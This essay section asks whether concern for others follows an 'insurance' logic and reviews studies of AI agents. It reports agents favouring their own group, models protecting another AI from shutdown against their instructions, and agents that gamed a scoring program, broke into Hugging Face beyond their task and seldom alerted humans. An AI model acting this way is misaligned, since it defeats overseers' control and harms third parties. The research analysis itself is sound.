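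No one can change places with an animal, but concern for animals varies a great deal from person to person, so that can't explain the variation. Caviola, Everett and Faber measured this concern with a questionnaire that asked, for instance, whether animals always count for less than humans. Among 242 Americans, people who gave animals a low status tended to score lower on empathy (a correlation of −0.46) and to approve more of some groups dominating others (0.42). Each trait accounts for roughly a fifth of the variation in the status people gave animals.

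People who gave animals a low status also tended to hold racist views, but this link almost vanished once Caviola, Everett and Faber controlled for approval of group dominance. An attitude to hierarchy could therefore explain part of people's indifference to animals and outgroups without the insurance account. The correlations do not show which attitude causes which.

The insurance account partly explains the neglect of hens and foreign farmers. Self-interest gives most people no reason to protect them, so their protection depends on something else, and most people make only small sacrifices for strangers. But these groups' lack of power explains the same neglect, and neither explains why people put dogs before pigs, why children save animals that adults would let drown, or why many players leave something for strangers who come after them. Neglect follows liking, upbringing and group loyalty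 more closely than it follows whether people could occupy a group's position.

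## How present AI systems treat humans and other AI systems

An AI system that strictly followed the insurance account would share with other AI systems, because it might one day face the same troubles, but would share nothing with humans. Nobody can yet observe the norms of systems powerful enough to ignore humans, but researchers have begun to test whether present systems favour one another. Most of these tests use agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by themselves and can use software tools.

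### Dividing points between groups

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, repeated Tajfel's experiment with 64 AI agents in place of schoolboys. They divided the agents into two arbitrary groups. In each trial, an agent split points between two others by choosing one of 13 columns in a table. The columns at one end gave more to one recipient and less to the other, and those in the middle gave both about the same. In some trials both recipients belonged to the same group, which showed how agents divided points when group membership gave them no reason to favor either recipient.

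When the recipients came from different groups, the agents shifted towards the columns that favoured their own group. The shift was statistically significant in all three versions of the table, which differed in how much the other group lost for each point the agent's own group gained. When Wang and colleagues then told the agents that the other group was entirely human, the favouritism disappeared and the agents chose columns near the middle.

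The agents treated humans more evenly than they treated other agents, although an agent could easily have landed in the other group of agents and could never have become human. The insurance account predicts the opposite. Wang and colleagues think that the models absorbed group favouritism from human writing but also learned a norm of treating humans well, which they apply only when they recognise that they are dealing with a human. They report that the favouritism can persist when agents are unsure whether the others are human. If they are right, a person who sends an AI assistant to bargain for him might lose this protection, because the other side would see only another AI system.

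No humans took part, so the experiment shows how agents respond to a description of humans. The agents also had nothing at stake, since they divided points between others. Tajfel's experiment is famous enough that a model's training data may include many accounts of it, and the model may have reproduced the usual result.

### A taste for model-written text

Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *AI AI Bias*, looked for favouritism in decisions closer to ordinary business. They adapted their design from studies of job discrimination, in which researchers send employers identical applications under names that suggest different ethnic backgrounds. They took 109 products and 100 scientific papers, each with a description or abstract written by a human, and had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write new ones. Then they presented the human and AI versions for the same item as two different options, and asked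 models which product to buy or which paper to include in a literature review. Research assistants faced the same choices without knowing who had written each version.

| Who chose | Chose the product with GPT-4's description | Chose the paper with GPT-4's abstract |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 88% | 77% |
| GPT-3.5 | 89% | 70% |
| Llama-3-70b | 89% | 82% |
| Research assistants | 28% | 60% |

The human assistants had no preference in about 8% of cases, which the table counts as not choosing GPT-4's text. Laurito and colleagues concluded that the models discriminated against human sellers of products. They drew no firm conclusion about papers, because the assistants also liked GPT-4's abstracts, so GPT-4 may just write good ones.

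Laurito and colleagues acknowledge that the small group of assistants is a weak point. Some models also tended to pick whichever option came first, as GPT-4 did for about 75% of products. Each pair appeared in both orders, so this tendency could not create a preference for model-written text, but it could hide one. If a model takes the first option 80% of the time regardless of the text, and picks the model-written text in 90% of the other cases, it will choose model-written text only 58% of the time overall.

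A larger version of the study appeared in the journal PNAS in 2025 and drew a published letter and a reply. It used five models both as writers and as judges, and added summaries of 250 films. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Žatuchin, 2026) reanalysed 21,828 of the choices to test whether each model favours its own writing. On products, models chose their own descriptions over the human ones 78.8% of the time, and other models' descriptions 77.5% of the time. Across products, papers and films, the advantage for a model's own text was 1.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6. The data would almost certainly have revealed an advantage of 5 points, but could easily have missed one of 2.

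GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both from OpenAI, also showed no sign of favouring each other's text, though this is only one pair of models. An older experiment by Tan and colleagues did find a preference of about 15 points, but the models in it were answering questions using passages that models had written. A model may have relied on its own passage because the passage matched the answer the model would have given without it.

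Žatuchin concludes that the models share a preference for model-written text. Familiarity may be one reason, since Wataoka and colleagues found that models give higher marks to text that is more predictable to them, whoever wrote it. This preference has little to do with loyalty to other AI systems, because a human seller can benefit from it by having a model write the advertisement.

Laurito and colleagues warn that paying for a good model might become a kind of tax on doing business, and that humans would do even worse if only AI agents had access to the best models. In that case, human sellers would lose out even though no AI system had adopted a rule against them.

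### Protecting another model from shutdown

In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (ICML 2026), Potter and colleagues gave eight leading models tasks that affected whether another AI system would keep running. In one, the model had to grade the other system's work, and a poor grade would lead to that system being shut down. All eight models sometimes protected the other system against their instructions, up to 99% of the time in some conditions. They did so even when it had been uncooperative, and more often when it had been helpful.

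Nobody asked the models to protect other AI systems. Dawn Song, the Berkeley computer scientist who led the research, said in Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) that the models learned of their relationship with the other system from documents they found while working. Duke University's *I'm Sorry Hal, I Can't Say That* (2026) gives two explanations that the researchers consider likely. Models may have learned loyalty from human writing, or they may have extended their safety training, which forbids causing harm, to cover the deletion of a working AI partner.

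*Peer Preservation in LLMs*, a replication posted on the forum LessWrong, tested whether this behaviour favours AI systems over humans in four models. It kept the history of the relationship the same but replaced the other AI system with a human employee, whom the company would fire after a poor grade. The models bent the rules about as often for the employee as for the AI system, and the differences were not statistically significant.

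The replication's main tests used 50 runs per condition. At that sample size, a single comparison would miss a real difference between 50% and 65% about two times in three, so a modest preference for AI systems remains possible. The comparison also doesn't show whom a model would save if it could save only one. Potter and colleagues have since set up such a choice, between an AI peer and a human partner.

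Both of the researchers' explanations, loyalty and a rule against harm, fit the equal treatment of the employee, since each could extend to a human colleague. The replication gives a little evidence about when the behaviour arises, because it includes OLMo-3-7B, a small model whose developers publish versions from several points in its training. The total rate was about 16% after the model had learned from example answers and 15% at the end of training, so the later training did not create the behaviour. But the example answers could already have included lessons about avoiding harm, so this does not rule out a rule against harm as the explanation.

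Insurance explains the results poorly. A model may be graded one day, which would give it a reason to want lenient grading in general, at least for AI systems. But one lenient grade does not commit any future grader to leniency, and a system about to be shut down cannot return the favour. The models' extra help for peers that had been helpful looks more like the gratitude Seabright describes.

### The agents' message board

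In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its agents could exploit flaws in software, and meant each agent to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared message board. About 700 then helped break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined OpenAI's records on behalf of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

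Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to solve in the way the test required, so they looked for a way to fool the scoring program. They shared information or ideas in more than 37,000 messages and asked questions or made requests in about 19,000. Agents often passed on discoveries that didn't help with their own tasks, and some left notes for others as their runs were ending. Wijk and colleagues noticed no agents that used what others shared while withholding their own work.

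Some agents went further and ran experiments that could ruin their own chances, because the results would help the rest. Recruiting agents looked for others with little budget left and pressured them to volunteer. Several volunteers crashed or ended their own runs. The sacrifice was often smaller than it sounds, since many believed the scorer would disqualify them anyway. One wrote that its prospects were "maybe already near zero".

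A small concern for the others is enough to explain such choices. Suppose an agent has a 5% chance of passing its own test, and giving up that chance would raise the chances of 200 others by one percentage point each. On average, it loses 0.05 passes and the others gain 2. The sacrifice is worthwhile if the agent values another's success at more than one-fortieth of its own. About 95% of the agents ran the same research model, so they may have treated one another's tasks as nearly their own. According to one researcher, OpenAI had also trained the agents to work with other agents in some settings.

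The agents seldom made explicit bargains. The closest to an insurance pact was an agreement between two agents to watch over their shared work, so that it would survive if either crashed. Agents that volunteered as their runs were ending could not have been insuring themselves, because they would no longer be running to receive help in return.

The agents harmed Hugging Face without its consent by gaining access to private databases and code. Many agents noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. One continued because the task was impossible and "peers doing it". Wijk and colleagues searched about 1,300 records for agents that thought of alerting a human and found between three and six, none of which did. Some wrote that it was not their task or that they had no way to reach anyone, and others reported their concern to the message board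 instead.

The group's rules seem to have left humans out, but there were exceptions. One agent refused to join the attack. Another wanted to email a researcher to ask for access to his data, and asked the board for consent first. A third vetoed the email as an attempt to manipulate a real person, and the agent that had proposed it obeyed. The agents had developed the veto to manage their own affairs, but here it protected a human.

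The agents' stated motives give only modest support to the idea of loyalty among AI systems. An AI system read the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour, and labelled 97 as hoping to learn about the scorer and 21 as mentioning helping their peers, strengthening the group or returning favours. Wijk and colleagues did not check these labels in detail, and they warn that the AI systems that did most of the reading often adopted the agents' point of view. An agent's written reasoning may also differ from what drives its behaviour.

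### Whether the agents made a social contract

The agents' rules came to apply to the agents themselves. The agents marked some operations as on hold and recognised "owners" of shared projects. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, some began to sign their messages cryptographically so that others could tell who had given an instruction. When one agent tried to postpone a risky experiment it had promised to run, another reminded it of the promise, and the first agent wrote that it would keep its word.

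Grinbaum (2026), in *The Hermon Moment*, interprets this through Jean-Jacques Rousseau's social contract, in which a crowd becomes a single political body through one act of agreement. The records contain no such act. The order grew out of thousands of messages, and Grinbaum thinks people will describe it as having a founding moment because they cannot follow so many small steps. He uses the contract only to model how the collective formed. He does not think it gave the agents' rules moral authority, and he warns against reading the sacrifices as altruism.

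Such a contract explains how rules can arise among agents, whereas the contracts of Gauthier and Rawls are meant to settle fair terms between people whose interests conflict. The agents on the message board had little to divide, because one agent's passing did not lower another's score. Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* that a real society of agents needs members with their own objectives, which they can pursue even when these conflict with the objectives of others. It also needs shared rules, the freedom to make decisions, and large numbers of agents in lasting contact. They find that existing systems have only some of these features. The message board had many agents and shared rules, but the agents' objectives seldom conflicted, so it is little evidence of how AI systems would share something scarce.

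### Why the insurance account remains untested

None of these studies tested the insurance account, which would require varying an agent's chance of ending up in the weaker position and seeing whether its generosity changes too.

| Study | Could the agent end up in the weaker position? | Did humans hold that position? | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | No, groups were fixed | Only in the description | Favouritism towards own group, except against humans |
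| Laurito and colleagues | Not applicable: each model only chose between texts | Real human texts, without the authors' names | Models preferred model-written text |
| Potter and colleagues, with the replication | Possibly, but nobody varied the chance | Yes, in the replication, as an imaginary employee | Similar protection for AI systems and humans |
| The message board | Yes, but outside anyone's control | No humans took part | Much sharing, few explicit bargains |

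In most of these cases the agent also had nothing to lose by being generous, such as when it gave away imaginary points or recommended a product to someone else.

### An experiment on changing places

A better test could give each agent its own task, with a score that depends on how much computing time it has. Agents in the strong role would get 10 units and those in the weak role none. Before each round, an agent in the strong role would vote on how many units the strong agents should give to the weak ones.

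The experimenters would vary the chance that, after the vote, the agent will swap places with whoever holds the weak role, and whether AI agents or humans hold that role. They would state the chance truthfully. The humans would be real people who needed the computing time for paid work, so that the agent's vote affected them.

If the score rises with the square root of computing time, the earlier formula gives the vote of a strict insurer. With an even chance of swapping places, almost everyone votes for an equal split, whatever their motive. Votes differ by motive when the chance is small or zero.

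| What drives the vote | AI in the weak role, no chance of swapping | AI in the weak role, one chance in four | Humans in the weak role, no chance of swapping | Humans in the weak role, one chance in four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance alone | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Role reversal with an equal chance of being anyone | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Insurance and loyalty to AI systems | More than 0 | More than 1 | 0 | 1 |
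| Insurance and concern for humans | 0 | 1 | More than 0 | More than 1 |

In this version, a selfish agent gives humans something when it might take their place, although it would rather help only weak AI systems. A further version would therefore have humans and AI agents share the weak role, with the voter setting a separate transfer for each. A selfish agent that might become weak, but never human, would give to the AI agents as insurance and leave the humans nothing. If it gave both the same, insurance could not be its only motive. This version tests the exclusion argument most directly, because the two weak groups differ only in whether the voter could join them.

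The votes should be secret and final, and the weak should have no way to refuse or retaliate. Otherwise an agent might be generous to protect its reputation or avoid trouble, and the experiment would again fail to separate the effect of possibly changing places from the effect of power.

A model that recognised the experiment might give the answer philosophers admire, because its training data includes a great deal about Rawls. Real stakes and neutral wording would help. So would many rounds in which agents swapped places, so that the experimenters could see whether votes changed with experience. The agents should also come from different developers, because copies of one model may count each other's scores as their own. If votes typically differed from the average by 2.5 units, the experimenters would need about 100 independent votes in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a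 difference of one unit. Repeated votes by the same model are hardly independent, so the experimenters would also have to vary the models and the tasks.

Votes by separate agents would show their individual dispositions but not any shared norms. To study norms, the experimenters could let the agents see one another's votes, trade computing time and refuse to trade with agents whose votes they disliked. The experimenters could then see whether agents shunned those that gave nothing to weak AI systems, and whether they also shunned those that gave nothing to humans. In later rounds, they could replace the lowest-scoring agents with copies of the highest-scoring ones to see whether a rule that protected humans survived competition.
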